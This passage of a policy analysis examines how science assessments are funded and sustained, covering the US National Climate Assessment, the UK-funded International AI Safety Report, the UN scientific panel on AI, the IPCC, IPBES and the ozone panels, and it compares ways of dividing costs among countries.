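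About 100 comments had arrived when the comment period closed on 9 September. A coalition of state attorneys general opposed the amendment, while the CO2 Coalition, which argues that carbon dioxide emissions are beneficial, called it "long overdue". The administration had not said when it would decide.

The same executive order applies to other federal agencies, so it would probably cover a US assessment of AI. Much of that assessment would deal with severe events whose probability is low or unknown. An official who disliked a chapter on losing control of AI systems could call its assumptions "overly precautionary" and ask for the chapter to be removed, even after publication.

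### What the former authors could publish

Some of the dismissed authors have continued their work outside government. In September 2026, a group of about 175 scientists, including some of them, published the first paper of the U.S. Climate Collection in two journals at once. One version, *Research Priorities for Robust Climate Assessments in the United States* (2026), covers selected topics on which research has advanced since the fifth edition and lists questions for further study. According to UA.News' *Dismissed US scientists publish climate report*, the topics include heat combined with wildfire smoke, the indirect economic costs of climate change and the risks to farming.

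It is unclear who paid for the collection. The authors had volunteered on the federal report, so they probably did much of the work on their own time or their employers'.

The paper went through peer review at the journals and should be useful to whoever writes the next assessment. But it is a research agenda, and the collection is not presented as a replacement for the federal report, whose fifth edition runs to more than 1,800 pages and covers every region of the country. Costa Samaras of Carnegie Mellon University, who worked on the paper, said that state and local authorities need current data to design protection against floods and extreme heat. A city engineer can more easily justify the expense of a larger storm drain with a federal assessment than with a journal article.

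No agency has to read the collection, and no law sets a deadline for the next paper. When researchers wanted to publish the cancelled nature study themselves, the Congressional Research Service similarly warned that their version might lack the authority of a government report.

Former authors could rescue an AI synthesis in much the same way, since the research they review is mostly public. They could do much less for an assessment based on government testing. Staff who left would lose access to unreleased models, secure facilities and classified information about threats, and companies might not share the same material with a volunteer group.

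### Acid rain and Global Trends

The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program faded more slowly. Congress created it in 1980, and it spent roughly half a billion dollars on acid rain research over the following decade. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 continued the programme and required a report every two years. The same law settled the main policy question by capping sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants, and the programme then had far less money. It published integrated assessments in 1998, 2005 and 2011, so the two-year schedule lapsed without anyone cancelling the programme. An AI assessment could lapse in the same way if legislators passed a major AI law and lost interest in further evidence.

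*Global Trends* was a public forecast from the National Intelligence Council, which advises the head of US intelligence. By custom, the council had published it about every four years since 1997. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she was closing the unit that wrote it. Her office said the draft of the next edition broke professional standards and pursued a political agenda. Because no law set a deadline for the report, outside groups had nothing to enforce.

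The climate authors lost their positions just as quickly, but the legal duty to produce the assessment remains, and a later Congress or a court can act on the failure to meet it.

### Warning signs, in the order they appeared

| Date | Event | What was at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 and 2023–2024 | Members of Congress proposed limits on the programme's funding | Money |
| Before 2025 | Russell Vought, now the White House budget director, recommended dropping the assessment | Money and staff |
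| January 2025 | President Trump revoked the order behind the National Nature Assessment | A related report with a weaker mandate |
| February 2025 | The administration restricted US scientists' part in planning an international climate report | Staff |
| April 2025 | NASA cancelled the contract; the administration dismissed the authors | Money and staff |
| June 2025 | Earlier editions disappeared from federal websites | Public access |
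| July 2026 | A critic of mainstream climate science became director | Independence |
| August 2026 | The programme proposed to amend the fifth edition | Independence |
| November 2027 | The sixth edition falls due | Compliance with the Act |

If the sixth edition is late, the government will clearly be in breach of its duty to produce one, but not until 31 months after NASA cancelled the contract. Someone watching only for missed assessments would have seen nothing wrong in 2025 or 2026.

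Money is the easiest loss in the table to replace, because the next appropriation can restore it. Rebuilding a staff takes longer. Keenan told S&P Global that restarting from where the authors had stopped would not be easy, because they would need technical support and a real commitment. Some authors will have taken on other work, and others may not trust a second invitation.

A loss of independence is the hardest to detect, because the report can still be fully funded and published on time. Outsiders have to check who picks the authors, whether the reviewers' comments are public, and whether officials can change the text after the review. Readers of the 2008 report, for example, could not check how the authors had responded to reviewers' comments, because the comments were confidential.

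CAISI has shown signs of weakening without a budget cut. Its funding has held steady, and the administration has asked for more, but the center has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head.

### What courts, Congress and GAO can do

A suit to compel the sixth National Climate Assessment would probably fail if filed before the November 2027 deadline. But plaintiffs could sue now over the research plan if the halted programme never produced the revision due in 2025. The Act requires a revision at least every three years, and the last full plan dates from 2022. The groups' claim over the plan was also their stronger one in 2007.

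Other lawsuits concern how the government treats climate research and advice. In August 2026 the Environmental Defense Fund challenged the closure of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, according to *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research* (Clark, 2026). Winning that case would protect some of the research an assessment draws on, but wouldn't require anyone to write the assessment.

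A dispute over a 2025 climate report from the Energy Department is more relevant to the choice of authors. Spring and Waldvogel report that a court found the department's secretive way of assembling its authors illegal. The plaintiffs relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires many outside advisory groups to have a balanced membership and meet in public. If Wielicki recruited a private group to write the sixth edition, opponents could try the same argument. The argument would not help them if he used only federal employees, because the law does not cover them.

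Congress has stronger powers, but they usually depend on a majority. Senator John Kerry and Representative Jay Inslee tried to join the 2006 lawsuit, but the judge refused because the missing report had harmed Congress as an institution rather than them personally. She suggested that they persuade colleagues to hold hearings, issue subpoenas or use appropriations as leverage. She added that Congress could amend the Act to let citizens sue and to give the public a right to the assessment. Under the text that the former programme leaders quoted in 2026, the assessment still goes only to the President and Congress.

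A whole chamber may be able to sue even when individual members cannot. The judge cited a 1998 case in which a court let the House of Representatives sue over census information it was entitled to receive. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, ten months before the sixth edition is due. Their committees can question officials about the report well before the deadline, and the House could vote to sue if the report is late. The President could still veto any new law they pass.

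GAO can rule on whether the executive has unlawfully withheld money that Congress appropriated. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a President delay spending only under set conditions and requires him to notify Congress. GAO's rulings do not bind the executive, but its head can sue for the release of the money. GAO did so only once in the Act's first fifty years. Private groups may not be able to sue in its place. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion in foreign aid, finding at a preliminary stage that the 1974 Act appeared to rule out the plaintiffs' suit.

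Even GAO would have a weak case that money for the climate assessment was withheld. The programme's only overall budget figure was a tally of what its members spent, and Congress had not appropriated a separate sum for the coordination office. NASA could cancel the contract and spend the money on other research without withholding any of it. A dedicated budget line would have given GAO a specific sum to trace.

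All these remedies would work better if the law set deadlines for stages of the work as well as for the final report. A statute could require the producer to name the authors thirty months before publication and release a draft for public comment a year before. If the 1990 Act had included such a rule, the government would have needed authors in place by May 2025, within weeks of dismissing them, and anyone with the right to sue could have gone to court two and a half years sooner.

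## When one government pays for an international report

The *International AI Safety Report* depends on a summit statement, a commission from the British government and that government's willingness to keep paying the staff. It has no law behind it like the one behind the US climate assessment, which a court or a new Congress can still enforce.

### How the report works

On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, the British chair announced that the countries present had "agreed to support" an independent report on the most advanced AI. The UK had already commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, according to the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The pledge covers a single report and doesn't mention money. In a statement to the UK Parliament that month, the government said only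 that the countries had "welcomed the UK's initiative", which suggests a British project that other countries approved of.

The UK government's published rules for the first edition give Bengio final decision-making authority and bar the report from recommending policies. The expert panel advises him, so a government can object to a passage through its nominee but can't block it. The UK government said that practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired the rules. But the IPCC's member governments approve its summaries line by line, and no government has that power over this report.

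| Part | Who | Role | Who pays, as far as is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yoshua Bengio | Ultimate responsibility for the report | Not stated |
| Writing team | Over 30 people, mostly from universities and research groups | Drafting | Not stated |
| Secretariat in London | Nine staff at AISI | Operational support | UK government |
| Secretariat in Quebec | Five staff at Mila | Operational support | Not stated |
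| Expert panel | Nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Technical feedback | Not stated; probably the nominees' employers |

The panel was meant to have a nominee from each of the 30 nations invited to Bletchley, according to the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report*, last updated in July 2025. In the second edition of the report, Bengio and colleagues list nominees from 29 of them, with none from the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers.

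### What is public about the cost

The UK government doesn't seem to have published a total cost for the report. The second edition's contributor and copyright pages list no funder. The launch announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), says the UK government commissioned the report and its secretariat is based in AISI, but gives no figures. AISI's budget announcements give one sum for all its work. Anyone who needs the total would have to search UK contract registers for payments to Mila, Bengio or the writers, or make a freedom of information request.

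It is also unclear whether Britain or Mila pays for Mila's five staff. At least some outside help was probably paid, since two advisers to Bengio became consultants to the report team in July 2025.

The cost of the British staff is easier to guess. If each person cost $250,000 a year, as the illustrative US budget assumes, nine people would cost $2.25 million, or about £1.7 million. That is under 3% of AISI's £66 million a year, and British civil servants may well cost less.

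There is no public record of any other country paying money towards the report. Their visible contribution is expert time. Australia's panel member was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Canada nominated its Chief Science Advisor, Mona Nemer, and Brazil nominated a professor at the University of São Paulo. If the 31 nominees from outside Britain each gave 20 days at $1,000 a day, their time would be worth about $620,000 per edition, which is useful but can't be used to pay the secretariat's staff.

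### What authority the report has to continue

The first rules covered one report in two versions, due in the second and fourth quarters of 2024. They also required the secretariat to explore options for later reports. The interim version came out in May 2024, and the full version came out slightly late, in January 2025.

The UK government (2025) made the clearest public commitment to the series when the full version was released. It said it had agreed with participating countries to keep providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", and that Bengio would remain chair "for 2025". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed AISI, added that discussions at the UN, in the network of AI safety institutes and elsewhere would inform the decision about a long-term home.

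Britain's promise to provide a secretariat has no expiry date, so its obligation lasts until the report has another home. But the promise doesn't quite commit Britain to publishing another edition, and it sets no budget or interval between editions. It also makes nobody responsible for finding the new home, so the search can go on indefinitely.

The second edition appeared under this arrangement in February 2026. In his foreword, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, wrote of the country's commitment to international partnerships but did not promise a third edition. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a public commitment to one, or of an agreed permanent host. The team may be working on a third edition privately. If it appears soon, the UK would presumably host it under the 2025 promise.

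The summit calendar may force a decision. The interim version came out in the same month as the Seoul summit, and the two full editions came out just before the summits in Paris and India. The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Bengio had advisers in place to plan the second edition by February 2025, a year before it was published. On the same schedule, a third edition would have to be half finished by now to be ready for Geneva.

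The summits are a weak basis for a long-running report. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) points out that each host sets its own agenda and that the series has only an ad hoc secretariat, and it argues for a more durable one. Its authors include Bengio and two members of the report's secretariat at Mila, so people close to the report evidently see the problem.

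Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he is offering AISI's expertise to other countries and that the institute will publish proposals for international standards. These diplomatic plans could give the report a larger audience, but could also take up the time of the people who produce it.

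### The budget and legal status of the host

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is currently well funded. The government's 2025 spending review allotted it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That would average £80 million a year over three years or £60 million over four. AISI's own figure of £66 million is between the two.

In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million, half the size of the 2025 settlement. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* does not say how many years the new money covers. The two sums add up to £360 million, the same amount of government backing that The Indian Express reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. But that article came out in May 2026, before the new money was announced, so its total must count something else, perhaps funding from before 2025.

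However, the institute has no founding statute, and ministers can change it by announcement. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced in Munich on 14 February 2025 that "Security" would replace "Safety" in its name. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious threats such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

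In July 2026 Burnham broke up DSIT. The department had existed only since 2023, and the Institute for Government, a think tank, considered its creation a rare example of a well-planned reorganisation. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Specifically, it is now part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which also contains 10 Downing Street.

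Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, long enough for three generations of leading models. He asked the government to ensure that AISI wouldn't lose momentum. Ruth Anderson replied for the government that a dedicated AI minister would now attend cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that she confirmed the £9.22 billion budget of the national research funding agency but gave no figure for AISI. The October announcement suggests that the move did not harm the institute's finances.

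In November 2024 Kyle said that a planned AI bill would put the institute at arm's length from ministers. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that the bill has not appeared under either Keir Starmer or Burnham. Parliament's human rights committee has called for a new AI bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but it lacks government support and has little chance of passing.

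Neither of those proposals, as Mondaq describes them, deals with AISI's legal status. No prominent bill in Parliament seems to do so either, and it is unclear whether Burnham's government still favours Kyle's idea. Even an Act establishing the institute would not secure the report unless it also required the institute to provide the secretariat.

### The case for and against a single payer

A single payer can move quickly. Bengio's team published an interim report about six months after the Bletchley announcement, while the UN's panel took about ten months from the resolution that created it to its preliminary report. Britain asked each of 29 other governments for one person's time, and did not have to agree a scale of payments, a host city or staff quotas with them.

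Having a single government pay also made it easier to continue without the United States. The US absence left the panel with one fewer adviser, but if governments had split the cost by the size of their economies, the second edition would also have lost its largest funder.

Accountability is simpler too, because everyone knows which government to ask if an edition is late. When the first full edition came out, the technology secretary wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee that shadowed DSIT, confirming that the UK had commissioned the report and provided operational support. Since DSIT's abolition, it is less clear which committee should follow the report.

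The main weakness of this arrangement is that one government can end it. Cancelling the report would save the Treasury little, so a more likely danger is that AISI's leaders move some of the nine staff to more urgent work, as could happen at any host agency. The institute now has to prepare international standards and brief the Prime Minister as well as test new models. Other governments have no contract under which they could object.

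Doubts about neutrality are harder to settle. Britain chose the chair, who also sits on AISI's advisory board. The report is Crown property and lists a DSIT email address for enquiries. Its secretariat now belongs to the office of the Prime Minister, who is campaigning for international limits on AI. President Trump, by contrast, has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). An official in Washington who disliked the chapter on losing control of AI could easily dismiss it as British advocacy, even if its evidence were sound.

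The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and the second dropped them. Planning for the second began in February 2025, the same month Kyle said the host institute would not focus on bias. The timing may be a coincidence. Bengio attributes the narrower scope to extensive consultation and a wish to complement other work, and the second edition still has chapters on jobs and human autonomy, which are well outside the institute's security brief. But readers have to rely on his account, because the same government employs the secretariat and sets the institute's priorities.

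There is also good evidence that the report is independent. China has a nominee on the panel, two of the senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the lead writers had no post in the British government. Bengio has the final say over the text, which protects it from the host and everyone else but makes the report depend heavily on one person.

Having one government pay was probably the right way to start. A treaty or a shared fund might have taken years to negotiate, and by then the first edition would have been badly out of date. The arrangement is less suitable for a report that governments are supposed to rely on for a decade. Britain could fix part of the problem while remaining the host by publishing what the report costs, committing money for two editions at a time and announcing how it will choose the next chair.

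### What a handover would need

Someone first has to decide who takes over. The 2025 promise refers to a home that "is agreed", but it is unclear whether all the participating countries must agree or only most of them. Britain could propose a host, set a deadline for objections and treat silence as consent.

The UN's scientific panel is an obvious candidate to take over the report, and Bengio already co-chairs it. But the panel's preliminary report covers seven broad areas, including culture, child safety and the economy, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A merger would avoid duplicated work but might reduce the most severe dangers to one chapter among many. Mila could take over fastest because it already has staff who know the job. But it would need new funding, and its close association with the report's chair would do little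 to strengthen the report's reputation for neutrality. A permanent secretariat for the AI summits would suit the report's timetable well, but governments would have to create one first.

The new host would need money before the British staff left. Keeping the nine London posts for a six-month overlap between the two teams would cost about £850,000, on the same assumptions as before. Without that overlap, the new team would have to work out for itself how to manage more than 100 contributors and several rounds of review. It would also need the contributors' contact details, the reviewers' comments and the database of references, and should ask for people's permission before taking over their personal data.

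A new host could easily reuse the published text, because an open government licence lets anyone do so with attribution. The title and website would need a separate agreement, since two rival reports with the same name would confuse readers. The countries would also have to decide whether the chair keeps the final say. If a new host gave member governments a vote on the text, the report might gain political weight, but it would take longer to finish and the most contested findings would probably become vaguer.

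The best time for a handover is right after an edition comes out, when the reviewers' comments are recent and the next deadline is furthest away. If a third edition is ready for the Geneva summit, the new host could start in July 2027 and would have about a year to prepare for the 2028 summit. Britain would therefore need to settle the choice of host and the funding before Geneva.

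## Sharing the cost among countries

If many countries pay for an assessment, no single government can end it by moving a few staff to other work. But someone has to decide how much each country owes and what happens if one refuses to pay. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which answers to all 193 member states, has so far avoided both problems because it has almost no budget of its own.

### "Within existing resources"

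The General Assembly set up the panel by consensus in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. In paragraph 10, it asked the Secretary-General to arrange secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates", using staff from across the UN system.

In UN budgeting, this phrase means that officials get no new money and have to do the new work with staff and funds that the Assembly approved for something else. Without the phrase, when a draft resolution would cost money, UN officials normally estimate how much, and a group of budget experts, the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, reviews the estimate. The Fifth Committee, where every member state has a seat, then decides whether to recommend more money.

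This makes a resolution easier to adopt, because governments that don't want to pay more have no extra cost to oppose. The budget experts have objected to the phrase for decades. In 1999 the Advisory Committee warned that it harmed the activities it was meant to support, and urged delegates to avoid it. The Assembly reaffirmed in 1990 that budget questions belong to the Fifth Committee, because it was concerned that other committees were settling them in their own resolutions.

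The existing resources for the AI panel were also shrinking. The UN's regular budget for 2026, about $3.45 billion, cut more than 2,000 posts, and several large contributors were behind with their dues. At a briefing on 4 February 2026, transcribed in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a South African reporter read paragraph 10 aloud to António Guterres and asked how "a system that has no money" would support the panel when the UN expected to run out of cash in July.

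Guterres replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" because the subject was of global interest, but he did not name a budget or a donor. He also expected member states to pay their dues and change the UN's financial rules, which require it to credit states for unspent money even when it never received that money. When asked why he thought the United States would pay, he said that "obligations are obligations". Later that month, Guterres (2026), in *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, urged governments, industry and civil society to contribute to the panel's work.

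### Who runs the panel and who paid

The panel's 40 members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington. More than 2,600 people applied, although the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* said the position was unpaid. Because all the terms end on the same day, the panel could lose its whole membership at once. The first selection took five and a half months from the resolution to the appointments, so the UN should start the next one by August 2028.

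Guterres had announced that the secretariat would come from three bodies: the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists 21 people from seven bodies. Nine of them, including the coordinator, Amandeep Singh Gill, work for the technology office. UNESCO supplied three rapporteurs, the ITU and the UN human rights office supplied two each, and the UN's industrial development and peace operations bodies supplied one each. Three editors came from the United Nations University.

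The editors answer to the panel on content and to the university on administration. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

Existing resources were not enough to support the panel's work. In the *Preliminary Report*, the secretariat writes that the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities" without money and in-kind help from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy funded from the fortune of eBay's founder. The secretariat gives no amounts, and the UN doesn't seem to have published a budget for the panel. It is also unclear whether the donations went into a dedicated trust fund.

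The unit costs in the illustrative American budget allow a rough estimate of the panel's cost. If the 21 staff spend half their time on the panel, they cost about $2.6 million a year. If each member gave 30 days to the first report, their time was worth $1.2 million. Flying all 40 members to one meeting would cost $160,000. The total is about $4 million, nearly all of it for staff and expert time that the panel is not billed for.

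The smallest of these sums, the cost of meetings, may be the hardest to find. *UN Transcripts' Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing (2026)* is an automatic transcript of a General Assembly session on 19 June. In it, Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of a body that the Assembly created, describes a three-day meeting in Madrid in April as vital to the report and asks governments to "continue funding such initiatives, please".

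Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that naming donors is not enough to manage their influence. They want the panel to publish the amounts, the conditions and the split between cash and in-kind support. They also propose pooled or ring-fenced contributions, so that nobody can link one government's gift to a particular piece of work. They stress that they have no evidence of capture. Their proposal still seems right, because a panel that warns about AI power being concentrated in a few rich countries and firms will face questions about accepting money from three rich countries and a technology fortune.

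### A first report on time, but smaller than planned

The panel published its report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN meeting that receives its findings, opened in Geneva. The UN had promised an "inaugural annual report" for July. The panel met that date by producing a more limited report, which it called preliminary, and the United Nations (2026) now expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

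Bengio told the Assembly that there had been too little time since the appointments to produce an exhaustive report. Members first met on 3 March, which left four months. They split into seven working groups and held over 60 online meetings, with most members attending two or three a week. More money would not have solved this problem, because the UN had taken much of the year to choose the members.

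The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the second Global Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, which leaves only about ten months between the preliminary report and the first comprehensive one. At the June session, the EU suggested that the panel also write shorter briefs on nine subjects, from cybersecurity to the labour market. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, said members had already spent far more time than they had expected. Each new brief would add to the members' unpaid work, so the EU has good reason to offer funding for the briefs it suggested.

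### The American objection

The United States opposed the panel on principle before it had published anything. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". When the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. A US diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence".

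The objection applies more to the Global Dialogue than to the panel, which cannot set rules or recommend policies. But the General Assembly created both in one resolution, and the panel writes its reports for the Dialogue. A government that believes the UN should have no role in governing AI could reasonably refuse to help the UN prepare for one. American experts can still take part because panel members serve in a personal capacity, and two members work at US universities.

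The US position also affects the panel's staff. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations, including the United Nations University, which employs the panel's three editors. UNESCO, which supplied three more people, will lose the US as a member on 31 December 2026. It estimates that the US contributes about 8% of its budget. Neither body has to recall its staff from the panel, but both will have less reason to lend them if they are short of people for their own work.

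### What happened to the climate, biodiversity and ozone panels

The same order covered the two best-known international science panels, the IPCC and IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity. It did not cover the ozone treaties, whose parties also commission regular assessments. The table compares them with the AI panel.

| Body | Duty to report | Cash | Work paid for elsewhere | US position, December 2026 |
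|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Its member governments decide on each assessment | Voluntary trust fund | Host governments pay the technical support units; authors are unpaid | Leaving |
| IPBES | Its member governments agree a work programme | Voluntary trust fund | Host institutions support the technical units; experts are unpaid | Leaving |
| Ozone panels | Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, at least every four years | Treaty parties contribute under a version of the UN scale | National agencies and employers pay most of the experts | Still a party |
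| UN AI panel | Resolution 79/325, every year | Voluntary gifts on top of existing UN staff | Seven UN bodies lend staff; members are unpaid | Opposed from the start |

The IPCC's trust fund spent 6.9 million Swiss francs (roughly $8 million) in 2025 but received only 3.8 million, so its balance fell from 17.8 million to 14.7 million (IPCC, 2026). Most of the fund pays for delegates and experts from developing countries and economies in transition to attend meetings, so these participants are the first to lose support when richer countries give less.

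The secretariat then projected what would happen by the end of 2029, when the IPCC's seventh assessment is due to finish. It assumed that 5 million francs would be set aside for an orderly closure. Amounts in the table are in millions of francs.

| Spending plan | Total cost, 2026–2029 | Yearly contributions needed to finish with 5 million left | Result if contributions stay at 3.8 million a year |
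|---|---|---|---|
| As budgeted, with meetings in person | 32.9 | 5.8 | Fund empty by the end of 2028 |
| Most meetings online from 2027; translation only of summaries and glossaries | 26.2 | 4.1 | 3.7 left at the end of 2029 |
| All meetings online from 2027; no editing, translation or printing | 17.4 | 1.9 | 12.5 left at the end of 2029 |

The IPCC can operate on its present income only if it publishes in English and delegates in the Pacific negotiate at night. Its reserve, which was worth about two years of spending, has given it time to look for other donors. The secretariat is asking for first-time contributions as well as larger ones, so some governments have evidently used the reports without paying into the fund.

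The shortfall began in 2024, so the January order didn't cause it. The IPCC paper refers only to "current geopolitical challenges", without naming a country. But the United States, formerly a major donor, had already stopped taking part in early 2025, and now that it has formally left, it is unlikely to help close the gap.

The trust fund's accounts don't show all of the damage. Each of the IPCC's three working groups has a technical support unit that organises the authors and drafts, and host governments pay for these units directly. In February 2025 NASA ended the contract for American staff supporting the group on cutting emissions. The authors were easier to keep, because a group of US universities and the American Geophysical Union took over nominating American scientists.

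IPBES depends on voluntary contributions, and a shortage years before the US withdrawal delayed its work without shutting it down. In 2017 its member governments postponed three planned assessments because the fund couldn't support them. They started two in 2018 and the third, on invasive species, in 2019. The US withdrawal had no such immediate effect. In February 2026, a month after the order, governments meeting in Manchester approved the IPBES report on business and biodiversity as planned. They had paid for most of that work in earlier years, so any harm from the withdrawal would probably show first in the choice of future reports.

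The ozone panels have the firmest arrangement. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, requires the parties to assess their controls at least every four years and convene expert panels beforehand. The parties pay for the secretariat and for experts from developing countries to travel, while other experts rely on their employers. Each party's share is based on the UN scale for dividing costs among members, and no party pays more than 22% of the total. The secretariat's budget is only about $6 million a year. The science panel has kept to the four-year schedule since the 1990s, and its next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

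However, a treaty doesn't protect everything the assessment depends on. NASA and NOAA have provided two of the science panel's co-chairs, much of its data and help producing the reports. The United States could remain a party, pay its share in full and still weaken the assessment by cutting those agencies' research. An AI treaty with a similar article would face the same risk if most testing happened in one country.

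### Dividing $10 million by the UN scale

The UN scale of assessments sets each country's share of the regular budget for three years at a time. Shares are based on national income, with discounts for poorer and indebted countries. No country pays more than 22% or less than 0.001%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%. The table shows what countries would pay toward the $10 million assessment under the 2025 to 2027 shares, first with the United States and then without it, with every other share raised in proportion.

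| Country | UN share | Payment | Payment without the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | $2,200,000 | – |
| China | 20.004% | $2,000,400 | $2,564,615 |
| Japan | 6.930% | $693,000 | $888,462 |
| Germany | 5.692% | $569,200 | $729,744 |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | $399,100 | $511,667 |
| France | 3.858% | $385,800 | $494,615 |
| A country at the minimum | 0.001% | $100 | $128 |

Without the United States, the assessment would lose $2.2 million of its $10 million budget. The other countries' shares add up to 78%, so covering the full budget would raise each country's payment by about 28% (100/78 ≈ 1.28). Germany would pay an extra $160,000, which is less than the cost of one staff member in the illustrative budget. These sums are very small relative to national budgets.

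The politics are harder, because China's share would rise to 25.6%, above the 22% ceiling. If governments kept the ceiling, every other country's bill would rise by 34% instead of 28%. China could also offer to fill the whole gap, but it would then supply 42% of the money, which would give officials in Washington who already distrust the UN's work on AI a new reason to reject the findings.

This calculation assumes that the United States stops being one of the payers, as it can with a treaty fund. Under the UN regular budget, it owes 22% for as long as it remains a member. If it doesn't pay, the UN does not automatically bill the other members for the shortfall. The AI safety assessment would have to share the remaining cash with the UN's other work, and officials would probably delay meetings and leave posts empty. A member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly,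 but this penalty is slow and does not replace the missing money.

A separate fund would have to send many small contributors bills of $100 to $1,000, which could cost more to collect than they bring in. Funding the assessment from the UN's regular budget avoids this, since each country receives one bill for all the UN's activities.

### Charging by AI industry, or forming a club

One could argue that countries with large AI industries should pay more, because they create most of the risk and earn most of the profit. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the UN panel's findings as reported in *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*, a syndicated story on the website of the Indian broadcaster NDTV. The next table uses those figures as a measure of industry size. It also shows an average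 of this scale and the UN's, and an arrangement in which ten willing governments, not including the United States or China, pay equal shares. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Method | US | China | All others | Loss if the largest payer leaves | Rise for those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scale | 2.20 | 2.00 | 5.80 | 2.20 | 28% |
| Computing power | 7.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 7.50 | 300% |
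| Average of the two | 4.85 | 1.75 | 3.40 | 4.85 | 94% |
| Club of ten, equal shares | – | – | 10.00 | 1.00 | 11% |

There is a good moral argument for the computing scale, but it would be a bad way to fund a report. The report would depend for three quarters of its money on the government that voted against the panel. If that government left, China would have to pay $6 million. Countries would also argue about what to count, since companies own most of the machines and can build them abroad.

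The UN Secretariat's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) describes another way to classify countries. It sets out five levels of AI maturity, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers", based on computing, data, skills, national strategies, international cooperation and the size of the digital economy. The paper is about help for developing countries, not the panel, but a fund could use these levels to charge flat fees and exempt countries at the lowest level. Governments near a boundary would then have a reason to understate their AI maturity.

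A club of ten governments paying $1 million each is the most stable option in the table. If one leaves, the other nine can cover the lost $1 million by paying about $111,000 more each. Ten governments could also agree on a scope and a host within months. But each would pay considerably more than under the UN scale. Germany's bill would rise from $569,200 to $1 million, and a smaller economy's might rise tenfold.

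The larger drawback of having ten richer countries commission the report is that most countries would have no part in it. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, cites a World Economic Forum figure that 118 countries belong to no significant international initiative on AI governance. Those governments often lack the staff to judge claims about advanced models themselves. They would gain most from a trusted report, but they would have little reason to trust one that the ten had commissioned. Britain faces a version of this problem as the only government known to be funding the *International AI Safety Report*.

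Universal membership also affects what an assessment covers. At the June session, India's delegate asked the panel not to focus solely on risks and to give equal attention to AI's benefits for developing countries. The delegate for the main bloc of developing countries asked about access to technology and finance. These are fair requests from governments whose citizens may lose more from missing AI's benefits than from a dangerous model. But an assessment that has to satisfy all of them will cover severe risks in fewer pages than a club's report could.

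Another drawback, Ressa said, is that forty people who must agree "build toward the center", so delegates should read the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Members who could not accept the text were free to record a disagreement, though none did, and nobody could veto the majority's view.

### Should the countries that pay control the report?

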